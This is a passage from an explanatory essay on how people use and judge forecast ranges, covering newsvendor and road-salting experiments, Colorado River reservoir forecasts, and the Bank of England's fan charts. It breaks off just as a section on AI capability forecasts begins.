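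All these answers are stated intentions. An emergency manager who says in June that 5 inches is the amount to prepare for may act differently in January, when there is a budget to protect and the mayor is calling. The agency's offices also emailed the survey to their own contacts, and about a third of those who started it didn't finish.

### Choices with money at stake

Experiments that pay people for good decisions avoid some of these problems. The researcher sets the costs and the odds, and so knows which choice is best.

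In the road-salting experiment, 51 students at Pennsylvania State University each managed the salting company for three games of 30 nights. Salting always cost 1,000 tokens. The penalty for leaving a freezing road unsalted ranged from 2,000 tokens on a Saturday to 10,000 on a Wednesday, so the lowest chance of frost that justified salting was 50 percent on a Saturday and 10 percent on a Wednesday. The students exchanged the tokens left from one randomly chosen game for dollars, at 1,000 tokens to the dollar.

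One group saw only a temperature forecast and knew that the average error was about 2°F. A second group also saw the margin of error for that night and knew that the temperature had a two-thirds chance of falling within it. A third group saw the margin and the exact probability of frost.

The two groups with nightly margins made decisions with higher expected profits and less risk. Adding the probability of frost produced no clear further improvement. The benefit was largest in the first game and had faded by the third. Roulston and colleagues think this was partly because the forecasts differed between games. The best strategy differed from salting whenever the forecast was within 2°F of freezing on six nights in the first game, but on only two in the second and three in the third.

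So people can use an interval to make better decisions, but this task was easier because the temperature errors followed a normal curve. When errors are symmetric, the chance of a temperature below a two-thirds interval is about one in six. That matches the best threshold for salting on a Thursday, when the penalty was 6,000 tokens. A student who salted whenever the interval reached below freezing would have been right on Thursdays, a little too relaxed on Wednesdays and much too cautious on Saturdays. With skewed errors, students could not have worked out the chance of a temperature below the interval from the margin alone.

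Dotplots avoid that difficulty. In the aid task used by Padilla and colleagues, blankets for a herd of alpacas cost $1,000, and failing to send them on a freezing night cost $6,000. It is again best to act when the chance of freezing is above one in six, so someone looking at 20 dots should send blankets when at least four are below freezing, whatever the shape of the distribution.

Choosing an amount seems to be harder than choosing yes or no. In the standard newsvendor experiment, people order stock before they know the demand. Brokesova and colleagues ran a version in which each unit sold for 100 and demand was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. When a unit cost 25, each missed sale lost 75 in profit and each unsold unit lost 25, so the cost ratio was 3, as in the repair example, and the best order was 75. Students, who were paid according to their profits, ordered an average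 of 53.9 units over 100 rounds. When a unit cost 75, the best order was 25, but they ordered an average of 42.7.

Researchers call this the pull-to-centre effect. If the manager made the same error with the repair and planned for the 54th percentile, the hire would last 13 weeks instead of 20.6, and the average cost would be $22,700 instead of $19,800.

The effect is well established. *Decision bias in the newsvendor problem with a known demand distribution* (Schweitzer and Cachon, 2000) found that people ordered too few high-profit products and too many low-profit ones, and *A Meta‐Analysis of Newsvendor Experiments* (Zhang and Siemsen, 2019) confirmed the pattern across 24 papers. The effect doesn't seem to depend on the setting. Brokesova and colleagues gave other students a pricing task with the same odds and payoffs but no stock to order, and the students' average choices were 51.6 and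 41.3.

Individual choices varied widely around the average, though. Of the 104 students analysed, only four made choices statistically indistinguishable from the best one. Sixty-six chose amounts between the centre and the best choice, and 31 were on the opposite side of the centre from the best choice. At least half of those ordering stock also tended to follow the previous round's demand, though it had no bearing on the next round. A road manager who buys extra salt because the last storm was bad may be doing something similar, unless that storm changed the forecast.

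Schweitzer and Cachon thought their results could mean that people start from average demand and adjust too little, or that they dislike large misses in either direction. Someone who wants the smallest average miss should choose the median, as though the cost ratio were 1. The officials who prepared for the midpoint of a snowfall range may have had similar reasons, but nobody knows whether the midpoint was the wrong choice for them.

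Choices improve with practice. In the 2022 experiment, choices that should have been high rose by about 7 units over the 100 rounds, a third of the remaining gap. Culverhouse College of Business' *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right* describes newer work by Deck, one of the experiment's designers, whose title includes the claim that experience "minimizes" the effect. But few emergency managers see 100 comparable snowstorms in a career, and the costs of each choice are rarely clear afterwards.

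An interval might help because it shows how far demand could move from the central forecast. Goodwin, Önkal and Thomson (2010) tested this in *Do forecasts expressed as prediction intervals improve production planning decisions?* Participants chose how much of each product to make for the following week. For some, making too little cost twice as much per unit as making too much, and for others the reverse. They saw a single-number forecast, a 50 percent interval or a 95 percent interval.

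The intervals didn't improve the decisions, and they made people respond less to the difference in costs, when a forecaster would hope for more. This experiment is the most relevant of these to range forecasts because people had to choose an amount from an interval with a stated coverage.

The task may be difficult because the chart doesn't show how far from the middle of the interval to go. If a shortfall is twice as bad as an equal excess, the best amount to prepare for is the 67th percentile. With normal errors, that lies 64 percent of the way from the middle to the top of a 50 percent interval, but only 22 percent of the way for a 95 percent interval. Goodwin and colleagues proposed a rule of thumb and calculated that applying it to 85 percent intervals would give nearly the best decisions.

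A rule that works for symmetric intervals may need changing for skewed ones. When errors are normal, the 67th percentile lies about a third of the way from the middle of an 80 percent interval to its top. If officials applied that rule to the repair's outer range, they would hire for 23.8 weeks, when the best plan for a cost ratio of 2 is 16.9 weeks. The extra cost is about 10 percent, which is tolerable, but telling officials directly that "two repairs in three take less than 17 weeks" would avoid it.

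Adding a best and a worst case may not help either. *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) reports an experiment in which some participants saw only past demand and others also read scenarios of how the coming period might turn out. Those who read scenarios chose production levels further from the best amount. Officials might handle goalposts better, since a goalpost is only a number with odds attached and not a story. Still, the result is a reason to test what people order, hire or close after seeing a new format, rather than adopt it because many say they like it.

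## Reservoir managers and the most probable inflow

Reservoir managers in the western United States choose an inflow amount from a forecast range every spring. Melting snow supplies most of their water, and they have to decide how much to release before they know how much will arrive. If they release too little, the reservoir may run out of space and flood the valley below the dam. Releasing too much may leave farms and cities short of water by autumn.

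### What "most probable" runoff means

The National Weather Service and the US Department of Agriculture jointly issue the official forecasts, according to CLIMAS's *Historical Water Supply Outlooks*. For the upper Colorado River, the forecasts cover runoff from April to July. The Colorado Basin River Forecast Center, a National Weather Service office, defines three volumes. Runoff has a 90 percent chance of exceeding the "reasonable minimum" and a 10 percent chance of exceeding the "reasonable maximum", so it has an 80 percent chance of falling between them and equal chances of falling below or above that range. The "most probable" volume lies between the two, and the center defines it only as its best estimate.

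The "most probable" inflow is in practice a median, although its name suggests a mode. The forecast center starts its model with current snow and soil moisture and runs it through the weather of each year from 1991 to 2020. It then takes the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the 30 possible seasons, according to the *Peer Review Summary* (2026) of the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the largest dams on the Colorado. Reclamation's own "most probable" forecast uses the 50th percentile for the first year and the median of past flows for the second.

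The difference matters because runoff is often right-skewed. Rare large storms give spring precipitation a long upper tail, so Boardman, Harpold and colleagues used lognormal distributions for spring precipitation in *Modeling Runoff Forecast Uncertainty Using Maps of Snow Water Equivalent*. Suppose runoff into a reservoir is lognormal, with a median of 6 million acre-feet and a log standard deviation of 0.4. (An acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot.) The reasonable minimum is 3.6 million acre-feet, the reasonable maximum is 10.0 million and the mode is 5.1 million.

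Runoff with this shape exceeds its mode in about two years out of three. A manager who knows this but mistakes the median, 6 million, for the mode will expect more than 6 million in two years out of three, when runoff exceeds that amount in only one year out of two. A manager who plans for the midpoint of the range, 6.8 million, will get less than that in 62 percent of years.

News reports can also misstate the probabilities. In April 2026 the Arizona Daily Star described Reclamation's "most probable" level for Lake Powell as having a 50 percent chance of occurring, and the lowest forecast as having a 10 percent chance. Those are the chances that the lake will be at or below each level. The chance of any particular level is much smaller.

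In *What makes a GOOD water supply forecast?*, the Colorado Basin River Forecast Center warns against relying on the central figure. It explains that its forecasts assume normal weather for the rest of the season, and that the reasonable minimum and maximum become especially important in extreme years.

### Fifty-one people and a nearly full reservoir

Werner, Averyt and Owen (2013), in *River Forecast Application for Water Management*, asked people to run an imaginary reservoir using probabilistic forecasts. They held the exercise at three workshops in 2011: a short course at a meteorology conference, a meeting for Utah water managers and a National Weather Service training course that attracted mostly forecasters. Sixty people attended and 51 completed the exercise.

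The reservoir could hold 500,000 acre-feet, and on 1 March it had room for only 40,000 more. Participants had to get it as full as possible by the end of July without overtopping it, and could release between 15,000 and 60,000 acre-feet a month. They saw box-and-whisker plots of the forecast inflow for each month and wrote a schedule of releases. They then learned the actual inflow for March, calculated how full the reservoir was, received a new forecast and revised their schedule. They repeated this for each month through July. Among those who kept within the limits, the person with the fullest reservoir won a small prize.

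Werner and colleagues based the two scenarios on real forecasts and inflows at Lake Granby, Colorado. They chose years when inflows fell near one end of the forecast range. Scenario A used 2010, when the water came late and June's inflow was at the top of its forecast range. Scenario B used 2007, when a dry spring brought much less water than the median forecast.

| | Scenario A (wet) | Scenario B (dry) |
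|---|---|---|
| Participants | 35 | 16 |
| Season's inflow compared with median forecast | 62,000 acre-feet more | 96,000 acre-feet less |
| Planned enough total release on 1 March | 9 (26%) | 14 (88%) |
| Actually released enough in total | 14 (40%) | 16 (100%) |
| Avoided overtopping | 5 (14%) | 16 (100%) |

In scenario A, about 120,000 acre-feet of water flowed into the reservoir in June. Participants could release at most 60,000 that month, so the reservoir needed about 60,000 acre-feet of empty space by the end of May. Most participants waited until they saw high inflows in May, and by then they couldn't make enough room. Nine people released enough water over the season but still overtopped the reservoir because they released it too late.

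All but three of the 35 had planned to release at least as much as the median forecast required, and several matched it almost exactly. Some left a margin, but it was usually too small. Werner and colleagues describe people planning for an inflow that had a 40 percent chance of being exceeded. Under the cost-ratio rule, people should prepare for a higher percentile than that if overtopping is much worse for them than a partly empty reservoir.

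Total inflow for the season was only a third of the way from the median to the volume with a 10 percent chance of being exceeded, and 125,000 acre-feet below that volume. If the upper half of the forecast followed a normal curve, about one season in three would be at least as wet. Most participants therefore failed in a moderately wet season with an extreme June, which is more worrying than failing in a 1-in-10 year.

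In scenario B, nobody overtopped the reservoir, but this was partly luck. If the median forecast had been right, participants would have needed to release 274,000 acre-feet, close to the five-month maximum of 300,000. Most planned to release less than that and would have overtopped the reservoir. Many planned to release close to 160,000, the amount needed in a historically typical year. Participants at the second and third workshops could see the historical medians, and some may have followed those instead of the forecast. People with experience managing reservoirs made large releases in March and April, while the others kept the level about the same.

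Werner and colleagues say that their data are not of laboratory quality, and they don't claim statistical significance or a representative sample. The participants chose to attend workshops about forecasts and were told to use the forecasts, so real managers probably use them less. The prize may also have encouraged risk-taking, because it went only to the participant with the fullest reservoir. Someone who left plenty of space was safe but unlikely to win.

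Software could make it easier to use the whole forecast. Werner and colleagues point to Denver Water, a utility that runs each possible season through a model of its reservoirs and counts how many would take the reservoirs past a critical level. This method works for any shape of distribution and accounts for when the water arrives.

### The Colorado River's dry misses

On the Colorado River, the main worry in recent years has been too little water. The Bureau of Reclamation's monthly *24-Month Study* projects conditions at Lake Powell and, downstream, Lake Mead under three scenarios: Most Probable, Probable Minimum and Probable Maximum. According to the February 2025 study, under rules adopted in 2007, the August study's projections of the two lakes' levels on 1 January determined the next year's operations, including how much water Powell would release and whether states downstream faced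 a shortage.

Werner and colleagues objected that these rules used the median inflow and ignored the range around it. Suppose the central projection puts Powell at 3,530 feet above sea level and a different rule applies below 3,525 feet. The lake could have nearly an even chance of ending up below 3,525 feet, but the decision would be the same as if that chance were close to zero.

The central forecast can also be too high. *Awaiting the Colorado River 24-Month Study*, published in August 2025, reported that the previous year's "most probable" forecast had put Powell's storage at 10.36 million acre-feet at the end of July 2025. The lake held 7.46 million and was 38 feet lower than forecast. Fleck, Castle and colleagues (2025) wrote that flows and lake levels had been following the minimum forecast since March, and urged water users to prepare for that scenario or worse. One of them, Eric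 Kuhn, had argued in 2021 that the forecasts didn't fully reflect the drying of the basin.

Their explanation was the 30-year reference period. Forecasts for the second year are based on past flows, so they will be too high if the climate has since become drier. Suppose a river's annual flow is lognormal with a log standard deviation of 0.3, and its median has fallen by 15 percent since the reference period. A forecaster who still uses the old distribution should expect 71 percent of outcomes to fall below the stated median, 23 percent below the stated 10th percentile, and only 3 percent above the stated 90th. The shape of the distribution hasn't changed, so this imbalance is one-sided error rather than skew.

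Recent outcomes fit that pattern. In October 2024, the minimum inflow forecast for the new water year (October to September) was 5.8 million acre-feet, according to *A recap of water year 2025 and what to expect in 2026*, a post on the Lake Powell forum Wayne's Words. Actual inflow, adjusted for the effect of upstream reservoirs, was 4.69 million (Bureau of Reclamation, 2025). For the following water year, the minimum forecast in November 2025 was 4.86 million (Bureau of Reclamation, 2025). By late summer, the Bureau expected a total of 3.52 million (Bureau of Reclamation, 2026).

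If the forecasts were calibrated and the years independent, the chance of two such misses in a row would be 1 in 100. But dry soil can carry a drought from one year into the next, and people examine a forecast's record most closely after it has failed. Two bad years are therefore weaker evidence of bias than the 1 in 100 chance implies.

In an analysis covering a longer period, Reclamation staff compared the model's raw forecasts for 1991 to 2020 with observed April–July runoff. Depending on the month of the forecast and the method of calculation, 73 to 97 percent of outcomes at Lake Powell fell below the forecast median. About half should fall below the median of an unbiased forecast, even when the distribution is skewed, so skew can't explain this result. If the forecasts were unbiased, the probability that at least 73 percent of outcomes would fall below the median in 30 independent years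 would be under 1 percent. Across all the sites studied, 49 to 69 percent of outcomes fell below the median.

An outdated reference period can't easily explain this result either, because the model used weather from the same 30 years it forecast. Reclamation suggests that errors from upstream sites add up at Powell. Forecasts for years after 2020 could have both this problem and the one Fleck and colleagues describe. The official forecasts may be less biased than the raw ones because forecasters can adjust them.

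A draft of Reclamation's analysis also confused skew with one-sided error. It cited the positive skew of runoff volumes as confirmation that the forecasts were too wet. Staff removed the passage during the review.

At least one recent forecast was too low, so someone who always assumed the outcome would be drier than the central forecast would have been wrong that time. In May 2026, forecasters expected about 0.8 million acre-feet to reach Powell from April to July, according to ABC News' *Water supplies along Colorado River basin in peril, experts say*. The actual inflow was 1.14 million acre-feet, still only 18 percent of average.

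### What Reclamation changed

The Bureau of Reclamation first responded by changing how it ran the dams. In its December 2025 study, it planned to hold back 0.598 million acre-feet in Lake Powell until the spring to keep the lake from falling below 3,525 feet (Bureau of Reclamation, 2025). The outlook then worsened, and by February the agency expected the year's inflow to be 52 percent of average (Bureau of Reclamation, *Spring Runoff Projections for Colorado River Basin Worsen*).

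Reclamation later cut Powell's planned release for the year from 7.48 to 6.00 million acre-feet and arranged to send up to 1 million more from Flaming Gorge, a reservoir upstream. Coyote Gulch's *Reclamation* (2026) reproduces the agency's explanation that it expected the lake to fall below 3,500 feet. Glen Canyon Dam, which holds back Lake Powell, can't generate power when the lake is below 3,490 feet.

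The agency also reviewed its forecasting methods. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Peer Review Plan* (2026) recommends replacing the three second-year scenarios with the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles from the forecast center's model, and changing the labels to match. The current labels are inconsistent because the second-year "minimum" and "maximum" use the 25th and 75th percentiles of past flows. Half of past flows fall between those percentiles, but the Bureau of Reclamation (2026) puts coverage of future lake levels at about 80 percent without distinguishing between the years.

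For the first year, the plan recommends calculating the percentiles for each month and adding them up. This widens the range, because a very dry April doesn't guarantee a very dry May, June and July. One reviewer warned that the second-year range, when used to project lake levels, behaved more like a 5th-to-100th percentile range than a 10th-to-90th. Staff attributed this to the model of dam operations and left that problem, along with the wet bias in the inflow forecasts, for future work.

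The recommendations had not replaced the old scenarios by August 2026. Western Water's *Lake Powell faces low-elevation operations in 2027* (2026) describes a study that still used the "Most Probable" label and historical flows for the second year.

The operating rules have changed more. The 2007 rules expire at the end of 2026, and in August the Interior Department (2026) issued new guidelines for 2027 and 2028. These set a goal of keeping Powell above 3,510 feet and cut supplies to Arizona, California and Nevada by 1.25 million acre-feet a year, according to KSL's *Feds establish goal for Lake Powell elevations with finalized 2-year plan*. Officials will set exact releases in April 2027, when they know more about the winter's snow.

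To protect a minimum level, managers need to know the chance of falling below it, which depends on the lower tail of the forecast. Waiting until April also gives them a better forecast. The same approach failed in the workshop because the reservoir was nearly full and participants couldn't empty it quickly. Powell has plenty of room, so the main risk of waiting is that managers will already have released water they later need.

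Heavy autumn rain has since eased the immediate danger. By November, Powell had risen about 22 feet from its record low in mid-September but was still about 6 feet lower than a year earlier, according to KJZZ's *Even with heavy rainfall, Lake Powell is still about 6 feet lower* (2026). The rise doesn't show that the forecasts are now unbiased, since a forecast that is usually too wet will sometimes be too dry. Most of the lake's water comes from snowmelt, and the winter's snow hasn't accumulated yet.

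### Californian managers who hold water back

Evidence from California suggests that reservoir managers respond to forecast uncertainty. In *Uncertainty in Seasonal Runoff Forecasts Affects Water Management Decisions*, Stillinger, Costello and colleagues studied April–July releases from reservoirs on the western slope of the Sierra Nevada. They analyzed 416 observations using a statistical model with fixed effects, which remove lasting differences between reservoirs. For the same mean forecast and available storage, managers released about 6 units less when forecast uncertainty rose by 10 units. Stillinger and colleagues conclude that managers hedge against getting less water than forecast.

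This finding can be consistent with the workshop, where people relied on the median and paid too little attention to the tails. Werner and colleagues examined whether people left enough margin, while Stillinger and colleagues examined whether releases changed as uncertainty grew. Someone who always plans for the 60th percentile of inflow will leave a wider margin when the forecast is more uncertain, but that margin can still be too small.

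The dangers also differed. In the workshop, the worst outcome was an overflowing reservoir, which was a reason to release more water when uncertainty was high. The Californian managers seem to have worried more about shortages, which are a reason to release less. Werner and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which water agencies named reliable delivery and water quality as their top priorities. In California, uncertainty also reduced releases less when the forecast volume was higher, perhaps because managers then had more reason to worry about floods.

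How cautious the managers were depends on how uncertainty was measured. If it was measured as a standard deviation and runoff is normally distributed, cutting releases by 6 units for every 10 units of uncertainty is like planning for the 27th percentile of runoff. If it was measured as the width of an 80 percent range, the same cut is like planning for the 6th percentile, which is far more cautious.

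Managers may have been responding partly to drought itself. Boardman and colleagues found that forecasts become more uncertain when there is little snow, because spring storms then make up more of the runoff. They also report that an aerial survey showing below-average snow was a key reason managers limited early releases in 2021. Stillinger and colleagues accounted for the forecast volume, but managers may have known things about a dry year that the volume didn't capture.

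Skew could also explain the California result, even if managers don't hedge at all. If runoff is right-skewed and its mean stays the same, greater uncertainty lowers the median. For a lognormal distribution with a mean of 100 units, raising the log standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.6 increases the ordinary standard deviation from 31 to 66 units and lowers the median from 96 to 84. A manager who released the median would therefore release about 3.4 units less for every 10 units of added standard deviation, more than half the effect found in California. This explanation works only if the study's "mean forecast" was a mean. If it was a median, like the "most probable" forecast on the Colorado, a manager who followed it would not have changed releases as uncertainty grew.

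## How a forecast is judged once the outcome is known

Two very dry years on the Colorado River were enough to make people doubt the forecasts. Many users have even less evidence, because they see only one forecast and one outcome. In experiments, people in that position mostly check whether the outcome fell inside the stated interval and pay little attention to how often the forecaster expected to miss. This habit could lead people to judge skewed forecasts especially harshly, because nearly all the misses may fall on the same side.

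### Inside or outside the interval

*The boundary effect* (Teigen, Løhre and Hohle, 2018) reports five experiments on how people rate forecasts after the event. In one, 248 American online workers read about two geologists who had predicted how far a flood would spread. One gave a 50 percent probability of 4 to 7 km, and the other gave a 90 percent probability of 2 to 9 km. Participants then learned that the water had reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, depending on their group. All four distances are outside the narrow interval and within the wide one. On a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct), the geologist with the narrow interval received an average rating of 3.2, and the one with the wide interval received 6.1.

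Yet both geologists could have had the same probability curve in mind, because a normal curve with half its probability between 4 and 7 km has 90 percent of it between about 1.8 and 9.2 km. The participants had noticed the percentages, since 87 percent of them thought the geologist with the wide interval was more certain. They still marked down the geologist with the narrow interval for a miss, even though that forecast had given a miss a 50 percent chance. Larger misses earned lower ratings, but whether the water stopped short of the narrow interval or went beyond it made no clear difference.

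In another experiment, stating the most likely value made little difference to how people judged a forecast. The 250 participants read that one geologist expected lava to flow 25 to 35 km and another expected 5 to 55 km. Half of them also read that both geologists thought 30 km most likely. The lava then flowed 45, 55 or 65 km. With or without the 30 km estimate, people rated the wide forecast about equally correct at 45 km and at 55 km, the upper end of its range, and clearly less correct at 65 km.

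A closer central estimate didn't make a narrow interval seem more correct either. The researchers gave 170 Norwegian psychology students only one forecast of each event, so that they couldn't compare a wide interval with a narrow one. For a flood that reached 8 km, some students had read "2 to 8 km, most likely 5" and others "5 to 7 km, most likely 6". Students rated the second forecast less correct, although its central estimate was closer. Telling some of them that the wide interval was 90 percent likely and the narrow one 70 percent likely had no clear effect. Among the 130 students who took a numeracy test, those with high scores distinguished even more sharply between the two intervals, so poor arithmetic probably doesn't explain the result.

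People judge single-number forecasts differently from ranges. In the fourth experiment, one hydrologist predicted that a lake would "most likely" rise by 40 cm, and another that it would "most likely" rise by 20 to 60 cm. The researchers divided 180 students into four groups and told each group that the lake had risen by a different amount (40, 50, 60 or 70 cm). The group told 40 cm rated the single number as more correct than the range. Ratings of the single number were lower with each additional 10 cm, while ratings of the range stayed about level up to 60 cm and dropped at 70 cm. Ratings of the hydrologists' expertise and trustworthiness followed the same pattern.

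In the last experiment, which changed the wording, an agency had forecast that a lake would rise by 20 to 60 cm, and 195 students filled in the numbers that two of its hydrologists would use. Half wrote that the lake would "most likely" rise by 40 cm, and 79 percent wrote that it "can" rise by 60 cm, the top of the range. When Teigen and colleagues then told them the outcome, students who had chosen 40 and 60 cm thought the "can" forecast was correct even when the lake rose by 70 cm, beyond the agency's range. The boundary effect disappeared because "can" describes a high value without ruling out higher ones.

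An engineer who says that a repair "can take 33 weeks" will probably escape blame if it takes 38. Nobody has tested whether the more informative statement "one repair in ten takes longer than 33 weeks" protects the engineer equally well.

The researchers acknowledge that there is no single correct rating for a forecast after one outcome. But it is hard to defend giving such different ratings to two forecasts that could express the same beliefs. People also don't always favour wide ranges, despite the boundary effect. Teigen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people learned that the air distance from Chicago to New York is 713 miles. Ninety percent preferred an estimate of 730 to 780 miles, which is wrong, to one of 700 to 1,500 miles, which is right but nearly useless. The experimenters asked which estimate people preferred, not which was more accurate.

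### Twenty repairs

All five experiments used single outcomes, and none isolated the effect of skew, so applying their results to a series of skewed forecasts requires inference.

Suppose a calibrated engineer forecasts 20 independent repairs, each with the lognormal distribution used earlier (median 12 weeks, log standard deviation 0.8), and publishes a 50 percent likely band for each. The table shows the results the manager should expect.

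| | Equal-tailed band | Shortest band |
|---|---|---|
| Band in weeks | 7.0 to 20.6 | 3.1 to 13.1 |
| Repairs inside the band | 10 | 10 |
| Longer than the band | 5 | 9 |
| Shorter than the band | 5 | 1 |
| Average overrun past the top | 16 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Average shortfall below the bottom | 2 weeks | under 1 week |

With the shortest band, a calibrated engineer can look optimistic, because about nine repairs should finish after the band for every one that finishes before it. There is even a 40 percent chance that none of the 20 repairs will finish before the band starts. A manager who assumes that misses are equally likely on both sides would calculate only a 2 percent chance of a split as uneven as nine to one, and could reasonably conclude that the engineer is biased.

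With the equal-tailed band, misses above and below are equally common but not equally large. A repair can finish at most 7 weeks below the bottom of that band, but it can overrun the top by a year. Participants in the flood experiment judged large misses more harshly than small ones. If managers do the same, the long repairs will affect their opinion of the engineer most, whichever band they saw.

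The engineer can reduce this problem by stating the expected misses in advance, for example "of 20 repairs like this, expect about nine to run past the band and one to finish before it". A matching record doesn't prove that the engineer is calibrated, because the overoptimistic engineer described earlier would have a similar one. The stated median is a better test. About 14 of the overoptimistic engineer's 20 repairs would take longer than the median, and a calibrated engineer would have 14 or more such repairs only 6 percent of the time.

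A single-number forecast has no range for the outcome to fall outside. If people judge it by its distance from the outcome, as the students did with the lake, the engineer should give the median repair time instead of the "most likely" one, because the median is closest to the outcome on average.

### When a central bank misses

A second experiment by McMahon and colleagues, published with their comparison of chart formats, followed people's expectations before and after a miss. About 800 people, recruited to represent the UK population, each went through it twice, which gave about 1,600 observations. Each run used inflation figures from a simulated economy and had four stages:

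- **Stage A:** participants saw 12 years of inflation and the central bank's past forecasts. They then forecast inflation for the next three years, called years 0, 1 and 2, and gave a range for each.
- **Stage B:** they saw the central bank's new forecast, either as a single line or as a fan chart, and could revise their answers. Some fans covered 70 percent of outcomes and others 90 percent.
- **Stage C:** they learned inflation for year 0, which differed from the forecast by a small or large amount in a randomly chosen direction. They revised their forecasts for years 1 and 2.
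- **Stage D:** they saw the central bank's updated forecast and revised once more.

In McMahon and colleagues' experiment, each participant saw the central bank's forecast as a line in one run and as a fan chart in the other. Participants earned more for accurate forecasts of their own. The central bank's forecasts were the best possible given the information available, so every miss was bad luck. The researchers measured how far each participant's forecast was from the central bank's.

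| Forecasts for year 2 | Within 0.25 points of the best forecast | Within 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| A: before seeing the bank's forecast | 36% | 65% |
| B: after seeing it | 70% | 90% |
| C: after the miss | 41% | 65% |
| D: after the updated forecast | 58% | 84% |

One miss undid nearly all the influence of the bank's forecast, and the update restored only part of it. The researchers called a miss "unlucky" if it moved inflation away from the bank's forecast for year 2 and "lucky" if it moved inflation towards it. Unlucky misses pushed expectations much further from the best forecast, especially when the misses were large and inflation was higher than predicted. Among people who had seen the forecast only as a line, a miss of this kind added about 0.29 percentage points to the gap between their expectations and the best forecast.

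The next table shows how much further from the best forecast people were with a fan than with a line. A negative number means they were closer with the fan. The last column uses only each person's first run, since someone who has already seen a fan may imagine one around a line.

| | Both runs | First run only |
|---|---|---|
| Before the miss | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| After any miss | −0.01 (not significant) | +0.02 (not significant) |
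| After an unlucky miss | −0.05 | 0.00 (not significant) |
| After a large unlucky miss | −0.12 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| After a large, unlucky, upward miss | −0.25 | −0.15 |

McMahon and colleagues compare the fan chart to an insurance policy because it slightly weakens the forecast's influence at first, then limits the damage when a bad miss occurs. They estimate that the benefit after large unlucky misses is about five times the initial loss of influence. Based on the first-run figures, the ratio appears to be about three, and only for large upward misses. Averaged over all misses, the fan made no clear difference, so its value depends on how often damaging misses occur. By stage D, the difference between fans and lines after unlucky misses was no longer significant.

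The researchers concluded that the 70 and 90 percent fans gave similar protection. That fits the results for large upward misses, where the reductions were 0.24 and 0.26 points. But across unlucky misses of every size, the 90 percent fan reduced the distance by about 0.11 points and the 70 percent fan didn't reduce it. The boundary effect could explain this difference, since an outcome outside the 70 percent fan may still fall inside the 90 percent fan. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't separate outcomes inside the fan from those outside it.

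At each stage, the researchers also asked people for bounds on inflation that would "almost certainly include the true value". Between 65 and 75 percent gave a range narrower than the interquartile range of past inflation, which was 1.25 points wide and contained only the middle half of past values. On a normal curve, a 90 percent range is about 2.4 times as wide as the interquartile range, so even people who matched this benchmark were probably far too confident. The payment scheme may have contributed, because it rewarded narrower ranges as long as they contained the outcome.

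People tended to give even narrower ranges after seeing the bank's forecast. At that stage, their ranges were about 0.12 points wider with the 90 percent fan than with a line, or about 10 percent of the interquartile range. The 70 percent fan made no clear difference. Even the 90 percent fan therefore offset only a small part of the overconfidence.

The experiment has limited bearing on skewed forecasts because each run contained only one miss, so nobody saw a series of misses on the same side. McMahon and colleagues leave the communication of lopsided risks to future research. Still, a central bank whose inflation forecast is skewed upwards should expect its largest misses to be upward ones. In the experiment, upward misses did the most damage when they also moved inflation away from the bank's longer-term forecast, and the fan helped most in those cases.

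### Whether to keep the fan chart

After inflation rose far above the Bank of England's forecasts, its governing body asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review how the Bank makes and uses forecasts. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, recommended dropping the Bank's fan charts.

His main objection was to the judgement behind the charts. The starting width was based on past errors, which he thought defensible, although this assumes that the economy and the forecasting process haven't changed. The policy committee then adjusted the width and skew with little or no basis in data that he could find, and carried those adjustments over from one forecast to the next. He thought the charts gave a false impression of precision. The committee also didn't systematically connect the charts for different quantities,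 though a greater risk of high inflation should affect the charts for growth and unemployment too. Connecting them properly would take hundreds of simulations, which he considered impractical.

Bernanke also doubted that people learned much from the charts. Most of the journalists and market participants he interviewed thought the charts had little value for communication, and news reports rarely showed them. He proposed replacing them with a regular section on uncertainty containing the Bank's record of errors, an analysis of recent misses, a written description of the risks and, where useful, alternative scenarios. He would also have dropped the published mean forecasts, because the Bank calculated them from the width and skew of the fans.

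The experiment by McMahon and colleagues answers only part of this case. It is evidence that people who look at a fan chart can learn from it and react less to some misses. It can't show that the public would look at one in ordinary life, because the researchers showed participants the chart and paid them for accuracy. The fans came from the same model that generated the outcomes, so the experiment doesn't address the objection to judgemental skew. It also compared fans with a line with no band, not with the error records, words and scenarios that Bernanke proposed. McMahon and colleagues cautiously conclude that a central bank shouldn't give up a chart people understand reasonably well without a suitable replacement.

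Skew also complicates Bernanke's advice on learning from errors. He writes that a long run of misses in the same direction, if unexpected shocks don't easily explain it, is a particularly strong sign that forecasters should rethink their model. That advice is sound for a median forecast, but the Bank's central forecasts were modes, and he notes that its inflation charts had recently had a considerable upward skew. In the earlier example, with a mode of 2 percent and twice as much spread above it as below, inflation should exceed the central forecast two times out of three. An outsider can't tell how lopsided the errors should be without a number for the skew or a published mean.

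The Bank of England has adopted part of the advice. Its *Monetary Policy Report* for November 2026 has a central projection, two scenarios and fan charts. As Dhami and colleagues had announced, the fan charts reflect only past forecast errors since 2004, excluding the pandemic. This meets the objection to unsupported judgement, but it means the Bank can convey any skew only through the text and scenarios.

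Each fan should contain 90 percent of outcomes, and its darkest band only 30 percent. A reader who counts every outcome outside the darkest band as a forecasting error would therefore judge perfectly calibrated forecasts from the Bank wrong 70 percent of the time on average.

The scenarios suggest that the risks are lopsided. For the end of 2027, the central projection for inflation is 4.0 percent. The scenario with higher energy prices is 1.5 points above that, at 5.5 percent, and the one with weaker demand is only 0.4 points below it, at 3.6 percent. But the Bank doesn't give the scenarios probabilities, so readers can't tell from these distances how likely inflation is to land above or below the central projection. Once the figure for late 2027 is known, they will be able to check whether it fell inside the fan, but they won't be able to score the Bank's view of the balance of risks in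 the same way, even with many of these reports.

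## Forecasts of AI capabilities and arrival dates

AI forecasts often start from a measurement that is a wide, skewed range, whereas the Bank of England starts its inflation forecast from a figure that statisticians have measured fairly well. Many AI forecasts also give a date instead of an amount. Both the starting measurement and the use of dates affect which side of the forecast range has the longer tail.

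### The length of task a model can complete

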